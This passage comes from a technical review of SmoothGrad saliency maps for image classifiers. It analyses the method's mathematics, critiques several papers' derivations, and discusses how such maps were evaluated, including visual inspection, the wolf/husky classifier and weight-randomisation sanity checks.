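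A SmoothGrad map is therefore the best linear summary of how the classifier scores the noisy copies. A heatmap does not show how good that summary is. In the ripple example with σ = 0.01, the straight line accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the score. With σ = 0.1 it accounts for 99.5%, because the steady trend covers a much wider range while the ripple stays the same height.

In that example, fitting a line also estimates the slope more precisely. With 50 copies and σ = 0.01, the slope of the fitted line has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the averaged gradients, because the ripple is small in the scores and large in the gradients. This advantage does not extend to photographs, because an image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values and an ordinary least-squares fit needs more copies than that to determine all the slopes. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on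 the number of copies needed for C-LIME that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, while their bound for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of that number. In their experiments on small datasets, SmoothGrad also stabilized with fewer copies than C-LIME.

Averaging also provably limits how much the map can change between images. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, the expected SmoothGrad maps of two images at distance r differ by at most Gr/(2σ), so doubling the noise level σ halves this limit.

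The scaling with 1/σ is right, but the constant is too small. For f(x) = M|x|, the gradient is −M for negative x and M for positive x, so G = M. The smoothed gradient is M(2Φ(x/σ) − 1). Its slope at zero is √(2/π) M/σ, or about 0.8 M/σ, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.5 M/σ. The error comes from confusing two measures of the difference between probability distributions, one of which is twice the other. Correcting it gives a bound of Gr/σ. A direct calculation for two shifted Gaussians tightens this to √(2/π) Gr/σ, and the example shows that this constant cannot be reduced.

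The corrected bound, like the original, does not depend on the number of pixels. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) quotes a weaker bound that includes the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 518 for an Inception v3 image. However, a stable map may not be informative, since a method that drew the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

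### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient at all?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They used Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. Odd powers of the noise average to zero, so only even ones remain. With a single pixel, their result amounts to

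E[M(x + ε)] ≈ M(x) + (σ²/2) M″(x) + (σ⁴/8) M⁗(x) + …

Seo and colleagues expected a smoothing effect to appear as a separate term in this formula. They found only the vanilla gradient and a series of higher derivatives, and took this as evidence against smoothing.

But the series as a whole is the smoothing. At a peak of the gradient, the second derivative M″ is negative, so the first correction pulls the peak down. In a trough it is positive and pulls the gradient up. For the ripple with σ = 0.01, the series is

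1 + 5 cos(500x) × (1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − …)

The bracket is the standard series expansion of e^(−12.5), the same factor as before. The series is a poor way to calculate it because individual terms in the ripple grow to about 150,000 before they shrink, and it takes more than 40 of them to get close to the answer.

For ReLU networks the series gives the wrong answer. Seo and colleagues assume that the score has many continuous derivatives, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so all its derivatives beyond the first are zero almost everywhere. For example, if the function is max(0, x), with x = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, noise makes the input negative in 42% of copies, so the smoothed gradient is Φ(0.2), or 0.58. The vanilla gradient is 1 and the higher derivatives are 0, so the series gives 1. It doesn't account for the bend at zero because it uses only derivatives at x.

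In a footnote, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, but respond that neural networks can closely approximate any smooth function. This does not solve the problem, because two functions can have similar values and very different gradients. For example, the rippled score stays within 0.01 of the line S(x) = x, but its gradient differs from the line's by up to 5.

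Their other conclusion, that VarGrad is "independent" of the gradient, is true only in that VarGrad ignores any part of the gradient that is the same in all the copies. VarGrad is the variance of the copies' gradients, so anyone who knew the vanilla map at every nearby image could calculate VarGrad from it. Their claim that VarGrad has no relation to the vanilla map therefore goes too far.

Seo and colleagues suggest that higher derivatives may be connected with sensible explanations, since the noise-based maps look better. They did not test this, and they note that their series requires too much computation for a real network.

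### Noise as a filter

The ripple has a single frequency, but the same reasoning applies to more complicated functions, since under mild conditions a function can be written as a sum of waves. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) use this in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* to analyse the effect of noise. Frequency here means how often the score rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the photograph is, although they find that the two tend to go together.

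Taking the gradient multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency ω, which is how a ripple of height 0.01 in the score becomes one of height 5 in the gradient. Averaging over noise multiplies it by e^(−σ²ω²/2). The combined factor for the signed map is

ω e^(−σ²ω²/2)

Slow waves get little weight because ω is small, and fast waves because the exponential is small. The factor is largest at ω = 1/σ. For a pixel range of 1, this is a wave that repeats every 0.06 units when σ = 0.01, and every 0.94 units, almost the whole range from black to white, when σ = 0.15. Changing the noise level therefore changes which features of the score the map shows most strongly.

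It can even reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose the score is

S(x₁, x₂) = 0.2 sin(5x₁) + 0.05 sin(40x₂)

At x₁ = x₂ = 0 the vanilla gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 2 for the second. With 1% noise, the expected values are 1.00 and 1.85. With 5% noise they are 0.97 and 0.27, so the first pixel is much brighter. The order changes at about 3%. The second pixel matters more for very small changes and the first for larger ones, so neither map is wrong. But someone who tries several noise levels and keeps the map that looks right is also choosing which pixel appears more important.

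Bacha and George explain SmoothGrad as a filter that removes unstable, rapid fluctuations while preserving the more informative parts of the map. It does remove rapid fluctuations, but whether it preserves the informative parts depends on the classifier, because the filter suppresses fluctuations according to their frequency, whether or not they affect the decision.

Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a proof of the reversal for squared gradients, but their derivation has a problem. Their formula multiplies the classifier's spectrum (the strength of each frequency) by a factor that depends on the noise. For the ripple with σ = 0.01, this factor is e^(−50), so the ripple should vanish from the squared map. However, direct calculation gives a mean square of 13.5, of which the ripple contributes 12.5.

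The conflict comes from a step in their appendix. They define an intermediate function by blurring the gradient with the square root of the noise's probability density, which does correspond to multiplying the two spectra. But to obtain the mean square, they then treat the same function as the gradient times that square root at each point. Multiplying at each point convolves the spectra, which spreads each frequency over its neighbours without removing it, so the squared map keeps the ripple.

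In the two-wave example, squaring keeps the pixels in the same order at every noise level, because the first pixel's mean square is at most 1 and the second's is at least 2.

Squared maps can still change with σ because larger noise reaches inputs where the derivatives are different. Suppose one pixel has a constant derivative of 1, while another has a derivative of 0 that jumps to 10 once the pixel is 0.1 brighter. With σ = 0.02, almost no copies reach the jump, and the second pixel's mean square is close to 0. With σ = 0.1, about 16% of copies reach it, and the mean square rises to about 16, while the first pixel's stays at 1. So the mathematics is consistent with the examples that Mehrpanah and colleagues show, in which squared maps for a ResNet-50 look very different at different settings, but it undermines their explanation of them.

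They propose two remedies. One is to choose the σ at which the noise filter best matches the classifier's spectrum, but this rule relies on the faulty formula. The other, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over noise levels from 0 to 1. It does not need the formula or a single noise level, but it still requires choosing the range and the weight given to each level.

### What averaging can damage

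Smilkov and colleagues justified averaging by pointing to gradients that fluctuate between images a person cannot tell apart. The noise they recommend is much stronger than that. A noise level of 15% describes the typical change in one value, but the changes add up over the whole image. If the pixel range is 1, the distance between an Inception v3 image and a noisy copy of it is about

0.15 × √268,203 ≈ 78

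Nearly every copy's distance from the original is within half a unit of this figure, so the "local" average contains no images close to the original. For comparison, if the pixel values in a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25, a blank grey image of the same average brightness is 129 units away. In the plot that Smilkov and colleagues offered as evidence, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or a distance of 5 on the same scale. Their argument about invisible changes would support noise of that strength, but it does not explain why the best-looking maps needed 10% to 20%.

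*Gradient-Free Methods* gives a general limit on how much blurring can change the score, but it is too loose to help here. The blurred score stays within σL√d of the original, where L is the maximum steepness and d is the number of inputs. For this image the limit is 78L, which is how much the score would change if it followed the steepest possible slope all the way to a noisy copy.

Strong noise can hide sensitivity to faint texture. Suppose part of a classifier responds to the contrast between two neighbouring pixels, |x₁ − x₂|. The vanilla gradient is 1 for the brighter pixel and −1 for the darker one, however small the contrast is. With 15% noise, the difference between the pixels varies with a standard deviation of 0.21. If their original contrast is 0.5, the noise rarely reverses which pixel is brighter, and the smoothed derivatives are 0.98 and −0.98. If the contrast is 0.05, the noise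 often reverses them, and the derivatives fall to 0.19 and −0.19. With a contrast of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital photograph, they are about 0.015 and −0.015.

This would clean up the map very effectively over a plain wall or a clear sky, which fits Smilkov and colleagues' observation that SmoothGrad helped most on uniform backgrounds. But the same mechanism would dim an animal's faint fur pattern, even if the classifier used that pattern to recognise the species.

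The contrast example is a case of a more general cancellation. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a formula for the blurred gradient that compares each noisy copy with its mirror image:

E[(S(x + ε) − S(x − ε)) ε] / (2σ²)

If the score changes by the same amount for ε and −ε, the difference is zero and the pair contributes nothing to the signed map. The map therefore misses any response that is symmetrical around the image, such as a unit's equal reaction to brightening and darkening. Mehrpanah and colleagues make the same point, which is a good argument for squaring. But in the contrast example, the mean square is 1 at every contrast, so a squared map would show the wall's texture as strongly as the fur's.

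Zhou and colleagues made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 20% noise, and measured how often the noise pushed pixel values outside the valid range. About 12.6% of the values fell outside it, including some from every photograph. They call this proportion the method's "inherent noise" and blame it for the grain they still see in a SmoothGrad map after 100 copies.

However, the proportion measures only the inputs, not how much these values disturb the map. The grain could also come from ordinary sampling error, since using 100 copies instead of 50 reduces that error by only 29%. Any pattern that all the copies share could also cause grain.

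The alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level. At the recommended setting, σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, divided by 2.24. If the range runs from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 gets σ = 0.22, one at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise. This keeps most values in range, but it makes the amount of smoothing depend on brightness. Even if every value is valid, a photograph covered in random speckle does not look like the images the classifier was trained on.

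In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues cite the AdaptGrad work as showing that SmoothGrad suffers from out-of-distribution error, which comes from inputs unlike the training data. Their own objection is that noise can move a highlight as well as make it brighter or dimmer. If a bright spot appears at a different pixel in each of five copies, the average contains five spots, each a fifth as bright, and looks like none of the copies.

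They point to parts of the network that could cause such shifts. In max-pooling, noise can change which value is largest, and so which position receives the gradient. Noise can also activate ReLUs that would otherwise be off, which opens new routes for the gradient. In attention layers, where each part of the input draws on other parts to varying degrees, noise can change which parts are connected. For attention, they give a mathematical motivation but don't prove that the shifts must occur.

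Essafouri and colleagues tested the idea on a neural weather model for France with a grid spacing of about 2.5 km. They examined how the rain predicted for the Paris area depended on the west–east wind high in the atmosphere, and added noise to that wind. Across 100 rainy cases, the centre of the sensitivity map moved by 10 to 15 km on average, at noise levels that made the forecast less than 1% worse. The brightest point moved further, by about 32 km for a one-hour forecast and 115 km for a five-hour forecast. The longer forecast repeatedly feeds the model's output back into it, and the shifts seem to accumulate. The small loss of accuracy is not very surprising, because the noise affected only one of the model's 21 input channels.

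The WassersteinGrad method treats each map as a pile of sand and looks for the pile that takes the least work to reshape into all the others. With 20 copies, it takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad. For the one-hour forecast, slightly disturbing the input changed its pattern about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's. But its maps were also more spread out, and for the five-hour forecast it did barely better than SmoothGrad on a test that masks the highlighted points to see whether the forecast depends on them. The scores were 0.762 and 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016.

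A moving highlight is consistent with the mathematics of the blur, because the average is still the gradient of the blurred function. A wide patch correctly shows that this function is sensitive over a wide area. It misleads only viewers who want to know where the original model is sensitive for this particular input. The measurements come from one weather model and one pair of variables. Many image classifiers also use max-pooling, so their highlights could move in the same way, but Essafouri and colleagues did not test any.

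## How did the authors judge the maps without a correct answer to compare with?

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by looking at them. They reasoned that a numerical score requires a ground truth, meaning a known correct account of which pixels the classifier used, and nobody has one for an ordinary photograph. So they inspected two aspects of the maps, an approach they said followed five earlier papers.

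They called the first aspect visual coherence, meaning that the highlights should fall only on the object of interest, not the background. The second, discriminativity, applies to photographs with more than one object. If a picture contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey, and the map for "spoon" on the spoon.

### What the five earlier papers did

Only one of the five relied on inspection alone. Springenberg and colleagues compared Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient and with Deconvolution, an older method that also sends a signal backwards through the network but treats ReLUs differently. They drew the results for a few images and reported a "striking difference in image quality". Deconvolution depends on max-pooling, which their network lacked, so to make the comparison fairer they added max-pooling after training, and then repeated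 the comparison on a network that had it from the start. Guided Backpropagation looked cleaner on both networks.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to show where the object is, which is close to the idea of visual coherence. They showed maps for randomly selected test images, so they could not pick flattering ones. (They also averaged each map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, four years before SmoothGrad averaged over noisy ones.) But in their ImageNet contest entry, the maps also received a numerical score, based on boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Those boxes record where a person sees the object, but they don't show which pixels the network used.

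In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether a classifier uses the object or its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network answered "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A picture of that feature alone would have been misleading about what the decision depended on. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, although they showed only three photographs as evidence and also found a feature in the last convolutional layer that responded to grass in the background.

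Discriminativity comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, who wanted a good explanation to be both detailed and "class-discriminative", meaning that it localises the category in the image. They took photographs with exactly two labelled categories, drew a map for one category, and asked crowd workers which of the two it depicted. Guided Backpropagation maps didn't help the workers, who chose correctly 44.44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

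In the longer version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report that they used 43 workers and 90 image-category pairs, and collected nine ratings for each picture. Deconvolution scored 53.33%. They remark that it seems more discriminative than Guided Backpropagation, even though Guided Backpropagation is "more aesthetically pleasing". This is a useful warning about judging by eye, but the evidence for it is weak. If the nine ratings of a picture mostly agree, the effective sample size is closer to 90 than to 810 and each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither method is clearly different from guessing.

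They also measured faithfulness separately from how easily a person can read the map. They covered patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated these changes with the brightness of the map. Across 2,510 images, the average correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. This test compares the map with the network's behaviour, although covering patches has problems of its own.

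In the fifth paper, Sundararajan and colleagues argue against the kind of test it was cited for. They considered scoring maps by the share of highlights inside a human-drawn box around the object, but objected that the surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction. For example, Integrated Gradients highlighted some of the leaf in an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. They also considered altering the highlighted pixels and measuring the drop in the network's score, but the altered images may look unnatural, and the score could fall because the network has never seen anything like them. In every experiment they could think of, when a map looked wrong, they could not tell whether the map, the network or the altered data was at fault.

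That was why they turned to axioms, properties that any good method should have whatever its pictures look like. The two main ones are:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero value.
- Implementation Invariance: two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same maps, however differently they are built inside.

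Smilkov and colleagues did not check SmoothGrad against these axioms. SmoothGrad satisfies the second, because it uses only gradients of the score, but it can violate the first. For example, the score S(x) = (x − 1)² changes from 1 to 0 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Its derivative at x = 1 is 0, and noise moves x up and down equally often, so the derivatives at the noisy copies also average to 0. SmoothGrad therefore assigns 0 to the only input, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns it −1, the full change in the score.

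But even Sundararajan and colleagues judged some results by eye. They wrote that their maps reflected the image's distinctive features better than gradients multiplied by the image did. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they marked the visible lesions and confirmed that the maps highlighted them. So visual inspection was common in 2017, but most of the papers that Smilkov and colleagues cited also had other evidence.

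### The comparison on 200 photographs

Smilkov and colleagues judged visual coherence by inspecting Inception v3 maps for a random sample of 200 images. They found SmoothGrad's maps "consistently" more coherent than those from the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad seemed to help most. Their figure shows three photographs where smoothing made a large difference and three where it made little.

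One possible reason for the uniform-background result, covered in the previous section, is that strong noise suppresses sensitivity to faint texture. Another is that people notice an improvement more easily against a plain background, even if averaging removes just as many specks from a map with a busy one. A bright speck in a clear sky looks like a mistake, whereas the same speck among branches could be a response to a twig.

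To judge discriminativity, they drew maps for images with at least two objects that the network might recognise, such as a cat and a dog. SmoothGrad looked the most discriminative on the examples they showed, and Guided Backpropagation the least. They left open why Guided Backpropagation did poorly, but the result agrees with Selvaraju and colleagues, who had found that Guided Backpropagation's maps for two classes were almost the same.

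The paper leaves out most of what another researcher would need in order to repeat either comparison:

- how many people judged the maps, and whether anyone other than the authors did
- whether the judges knew which method had produced each map
- what rule decided that one map was more coherent than another
- how often the judges agreed, and on how many of the 200 images SmoothGrad won
- how many two-object images they examined, and how they chose the ones in the figure

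The missing count matters because "consistently" could describe very different results. If SmoothGrad had won on 120 of the 200 images, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 53% to 67%, compared with roughly 91% to 97% if it had won on 190. These intervals are far enough apart that reporting the count would have made the result much more informative, with almost no extra work.

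The authors had invented one of the methods, so knowing which method produced each map could also have affected their judgements. Hiding the labels would have helped only partly, because anyone familiar with these methods can recognise the crisp outlines of Guided Backpropagation. People who had never seen such maps could have judged them instead, as the crowd workers did for Grad-CAM.

SmoothGrad also had an advantage because Smilkov and colleagues had tuned its noise range by eye before comparing methods by how good the maps looked. The vanilla gradient has no comparable setting to tune. They do not report the noise level for the 200-image comparison or whether it was the same for every image.

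*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, lists as a major limitation of visualisation methods that the people who develop them usually judge the results by eye. *A matter of attitude* (2023) complains that researchers show a few examples without explaining how they chose them. Its own maps, for correctly classified test images drawn at random, looked sharper and less noisy, but the paper concludes that this did not prove them better. On selection, the 200-image comparison stands up well, because the sample was random and Smilkov and colleagues put more than 200 examples for each method on a website, where anyone could look at the maps and disagree. The two-object comparison has no such safeguard.

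### Subtracting one class's map from the other's

To show discriminativity in a single picture, Smilkov and colleagues subtracted one map from the other. They computed a map for each of the two classes, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and calculated

D = scale(M₁) − scale(M₂)

They coloured the result on a scale from blue at −1, through grey at 0, to red at 1. If the first class is "monkey" and the second is "spoon", a discriminative method should colour the monkey red and the spoon blue.

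The scaling affects what the colours mean. Suppose the picture has just three pixels, one on the monkey, one on the spoon and one in the background:

| | Monkey pixel | Spoon pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "monkey" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Map for "spoon" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Monkey" map, scaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Spoon" map, scaled | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.5 (red) | −0.5 (blue) | 0 (grey) |

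The spoon turns blue even though the "monkey" map is twice as strong there as the "spoon" map. Subtracting the raw maps would give 0.7 at the monkey and 0.2 at the spoon, so both would be red. Scaling is still reasonable, because one class score may respond more strongly than the other to every pixel, and each of these maps puts more weight on its own object. But a blue pixel means only that the second map is brighter there relative to its own maximum, not that the second class is more sensitive to that pixel.

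The picture can also hide a failure. Suppose the values at the monkey, the spoon and the background are (1, 0.2, 0) in the "monkey" map and (1, 0.8, 0) in the "spoon" map. The "spoon" map highlights the monkey more than the spoon, which a discriminative method should not do. After subtraction, the monkey is grey and the spoon is clearly blue, so the "spoon" map seems to highlight the right place. The monkey is grey because both maps are at full brightness there, while the background is grey because both are at zero. A viewer can't tell these two cases apart without seeing the original maps.

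A single extreme value can distort the colors. If the "monkey" map in the table had a stray background pixel with a value of 8, the scaled values for the monkey and the spoon would fall to 0.1 and 0.05. The differences would be −0.4 and −0.95, turning both objects blue. Capping outliers before scaling would prevent this. The drawing functions in the Google library, described in PAIR-code's *Saliency methods for TensorFlow*, cap them, but the caption of the 2017 figure mentions only the scaling.

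Noise within the maps also affects how discriminative they look. Suppose the difference between the scaled maps averages 0.2 over the monkey, but varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 66% of the monkey's pixels are reddish and the rest bluish, so the monkey looks speckled. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, about 98% are reddish and the monkey stands out, even though the average is still 0.2. SmoothGrad could therefore look more discriminative than the vanilla gradient just because it removes grain, without separating the two objects any better on average. Removing grain would still help someone reading the map, but it is a different benefit. Comparing the average values on each object would have shown whether SmoothGrad separated the objects better or only removed grain.

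According to the caption, the maps use logits, not softmax probabilities, as does the usage example from PAIR-code. This choice can change the result. With only two classes, the softmax probabilities of "monkey" and "spoon" add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The two gradients are therefore exact opposites, and taking absolute values makes the maps identical. The difference between them is then grey everywhere, even if the classifier distinguishes monkeys from spoons perfectly. Nearly the same thing happens with a thousand classes whenever two of them share almost all the probability.

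Keeping the sign would give the opposite impression. Suppose the gradient of the "monkey" probability is (1, −1, 0), so the gradient of the "spoon" probability is (−1, 1, 0). Rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The difference is (1, −1, 0), a bright red monkey and a bright blue spoon, whereas taking absolute values of the same gradients first would give a blank picture. Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values for ImageNet, but the formula in this caption doesn't include them.

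Logits avoid the problem of forced opposites but are ambiguous in another way. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the maps but not the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the logit maps are (0.8, 0.1, 0) for "monkey" and (0.1, 0.8, 0) for "spoon". After scaling, they differ by 0.875 and −0.875 at the first two pixels. Adding a function whose only non-zero derivative is 2, at the background pixel, shrinks these differences to 0.35 and −0.35. The network would then look much less discriminative, although it still gives every image the same probabilities.

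### When the background is the right thing to highlight

Visual coherence is judged by comparing the map with the location of the object. It is evidence of faithfulness only if we assume that the classifier relied on the object. Smilkov and colleagues did not test this assumption for their 200 images.

The assumption can be false. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. A faithful map of this classifier would highlight the snow and leave the wolf dark, so a judge relying on visual coherence would reject it in favour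 of an inaccurate map that neatly outlined the wolf.

A map that looks wrong can be useful because it can show that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of a classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that marked the regions it relied on, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered twice, so some may have thought harder the second time, but the change is large.

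Classifiers can rely on the background even when nobody has rigged them to. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested classifiers on ImageNet photographs with the object removed or placed on a different background. The classifiers could often name the class from the background alone, and a background from another class sometimes caused them to give the wrong answer. These results do not show how often Inception v3 relied on the background in the 200 photographs, but it would be surprising if it never did.

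Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 80 out of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 20. A perfectly faithful method would produce coherent maps for 80 of them. A program that ignored the classifier and outlined the most prominent object could produce coherent maps for all 100, so judging by visual coherence would rank it above the faithful method. Such a program could be simple, since *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that always pointing at the centre of the image located the object surprisingly often. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that edge detectors, for example, can produce maps that look coherent but have nothing to do with the decision, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports that inspection alone can favour compelling pictures that are insensitive to the model.

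This particularly affects the comparison with Integrated Gradients. The leaf in the butterfly image would count against Integrated Gradients, although the method's inventors had suggested that the leaf might have contributed to the prediction. A method that darkened the leaf would be judged more coherent whether or not the network had used the leaf.

It also complicates the finding that SmoothGrad helps most on uniform backgrounds. A classifier may well use a uniform background, such as a clear sky, to recognise aeroplanes. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) includes an example in which Integrated Gradients highlighted both the object and its background, while a version with SmoothGrad-Squared marked the blue sky as important. Most people would probably prefer the first map by eye. But on a classifier built to rely on a misleading clue, the smoothed method did better in the paper's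 tests of faithfulness. So smoothing does not always darken a plain background, and a map that leaves the background bright may correctly show what the classifier used.

Discriminativity is the better of the two tests, because the map has to change when the class changes. An edge detector would fail it because it produces the same map for "monkey" and "spoon". But the test also assumes that the network scores each class only by that class's own object, and other objects can be evidence too. A tennis racket makes a tennis ball more likely, and a network may have learned that. If the map shows absolute values, the spoon could also be highlighted in the "monkey" map because it counts against "monkey". The test would rate a map lower for showing either effect, even though the map would be faithful to the network.

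### What looking at the maps can establish

Despite these problems, inspecting the maps was a sensible first step. It takes almost no effort and reveals gross failures, such as an entirely black map or identical maps for two classes. The network and the image also stay the same while the method changes, so any difference between two maps must come from the method. This removes part of the difficulty that Sundararajan and colleagues described, although it does not show which map is right.

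Inspection also suits a method meant to produce maps that people can read, since how a map looks to them is part of the result. Smilkov and colleagues mostly limited their claims to how the maps looked, writing that SmoothGrad maps were "visually more coherent" and agreed better "to the human eye" with meaningful features. They only conjectured that the maps might also reflect the network's decisions more accurately. They gave the paper as a talk at a workshop on visualisation for deep learning, part of the 2017 ICML machine-learning conference, where it was natural to present a comparison of pictures.

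People can also learn something about a classifier by looking at its maps, as long as they don't assume that it uses the object. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a classifier on images with every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then asked people to rate it after seeing its maps. With both vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for the one trained on the misleading backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both classifiers. People could often tell that something was wrong, though some still recommended the faulty classifier. Smoothing didn't change the medians, which suggests that a cleaner picture did not help people much with this task.

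The premise that there is no ground truth is also only partly true. It holds for an ordinary classifier and photograph, but a year before SmoothGrad, Ribeiro and colleagues had built a classifier that they knew relied mainly on snow. Smilkov and colleagues could have drawn maps for a classifier like that and checked whether the maps highlighted the snow.

Even for the 200 photographs, they could have checked the assumption behind visual coherence as Zeiler and Fergus did. Covering the object in one copy of each image and the background in another would take 400 forward passes, compared with 10,000 forward and backward passes for SmoothGrad maps with 50 noisy copies per image. If the score fell sharply only when the object was covered, a map centred on the object would be at least plausible. The result would be approximate, because a photograph with a large grey patch is unlike anything in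 the training data, but it would have identified some images where highlights on the background needed closer examination.

Smilkov and colleagues considered their own evaluation insufficient. They called the quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem, and in their conclusion asked for better metrics, including systematic measurements of discriminativity. For coherence, they suggested using existing databases of images in which people have outlined the objects. Comparing maps with these outlines would replace the judge's impression with a number that others can reproduce, but a faithful map of the wolf classifier would still get a low score. Later work has moved partly in another direction. *DANCE* (2020), for example, still prefers maps that highlight the object of interest, but it scores "qualitative coherence" by keeping only the most highlighted parts of the image and measuring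 how strongly the network still predicts the class.

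## Can a map look right and still not depend on what the model learned?

It can. Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same sharp map for a trained classifier as for one with random weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by keeping the image fixed and randomizing the network's weights. If a map explains what a network learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. This test doesn't require a known correct map, the lack of which led Smilkov and colleagues to judge maps by eye.

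### Two ways to destroy what a network learned

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. On Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues began with the layer that produces the class scores and worked down towards the pixels in 17 stages, randomising one more block at each stage. After every stage they redrew the map and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving all the others as trained, and got similar results.

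The second test shuffles the labels of the training images. The researchers trained a network until it correctly predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of these images. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, but not on ImageNet photographs.

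To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated
- the same rank correlation after taking absolute values
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the averages, the variation and the shared pattern of small windows
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture

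Ignoring the signs of the values can reverse the correlation between two maps. For example, (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a rank correlation of −1, but their absolute values have a rank correlation of 1. To check the measures, the researchers compared random static with gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used the signed measure to answer a criticism of their earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had reported that trained and random networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that for Integrated Gradients the similarity came from how it was measured. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly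 zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share that many zeros have a high rank correlation when the signs of their values are removed.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Most of the remaining correlation came from the image. When they multiplied digits by two unrelated random vectors, the products had an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

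### Which maps changed

The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed at any stage. The researchers also drew Guided Backpropagation maps for a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used such a map to find out why the network gave a particular age.

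In the Integrated Gradients map for a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks had random weights. The absolute values stayed correlated with those in the original map, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights. They add that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

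Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, its maps had about the same SSIM with the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

SmoothGrad maps, like those from the vanilla gradient, changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. The paper also plots SmoothGrad's curves for random weights but draws no separate conclusion from them.

### Why an untrained network can outline an object

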